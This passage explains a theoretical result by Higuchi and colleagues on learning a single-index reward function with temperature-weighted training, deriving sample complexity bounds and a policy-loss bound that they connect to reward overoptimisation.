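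The first stage is hard because a random unit in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with θ⋆. To predict how strongly training pulls the unit towards θ⋆, theorists expand g in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. If k is the lowest nonzero degree in the expansion, the pull is proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1. For g(z) = 6z² − z⁴ − 3, k is 4, so with d = 1,000 the pull is of order 0.00003.

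Higuchi and colleagues weight each example by exp(y/β₁), where β₁ is a temperature. This weighting resembles the way a KL penalty turns rewards into a policy. The weighted label is

y · exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + …,

so training also responds to the square of the reward. For this g, the square has a component of degree 2, which raises the pull to order 0.03/β₁.

Their theorem says that a constant fraction of the units find θ⋆ after a number of samples of order

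β₁^(2(I − 1)) · d^max(p − 1, 1),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here p is the lowest degree that any transformation of the labels can produce, and I is the smallest power of g that contains it. In the example, both are 2, so the number is of order β₁²d. The same formula with degree 4 and no weighting would give d³, or a billion instead of a thousand when d = 1,000. The network's activation function must also have a component of degree p.

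The temperature must exceed a threshold, or a few examples with high labels could dominate training. Higuchi and colleagues prove that this threshold can be independent of d. Earlier work required the temperature to grow with d, which weakens the signal because the signal shrinks like 1/β₁ in this example.

In the second stage, they bound the loss in true reward of a policy that uses the fitted reward at a lower temperature β₂. The bound consists of error from the difference between β₂ and the target policy's temperature, error from restricting the policy to a bounded region, and learning errors, which grow as β₂ falls. If g has an ordinary rounded peak, dividing β₂ by ten multiplies the error from the finite number of units and their imperfect alignment by about 56, and the sampling error by about 24. The sampling error falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so offsetting the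 increase in sampling error takes about 300,000 times as many samples. The coverage factor in the bound may also grow.

These figures assume that the second stage also weights examples by their observed labels. If the weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model instead, which is more plausible in practice, the general bound is much worse and grows like β₂^(−1 − D/2), where D is the number of dimensions spanned by θ⋆ and the hidden units. For D = 10, dividing β₂ by ten multiplies the bound by a million. Higuchi and colleagues see this as a statistical mechanism behind reward overoptimisation, though knowing more about the earlier model's peaks can reduce the exponent.

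The setting is very different from a language model. Text isn't Gaussian, a reward for text surely depends on more than one direction, and developers don't usually train reward models in two separate stages. Higuchi and colleagues suggest richer inputs and several hidden directions as next steps. The labels also differ, because each example here comes with a noisy measurement of its reward. A comparison provides no such number to put in exp(y/β₁), so the weights would have to come from a reward model that had already learned something about θ⋆.
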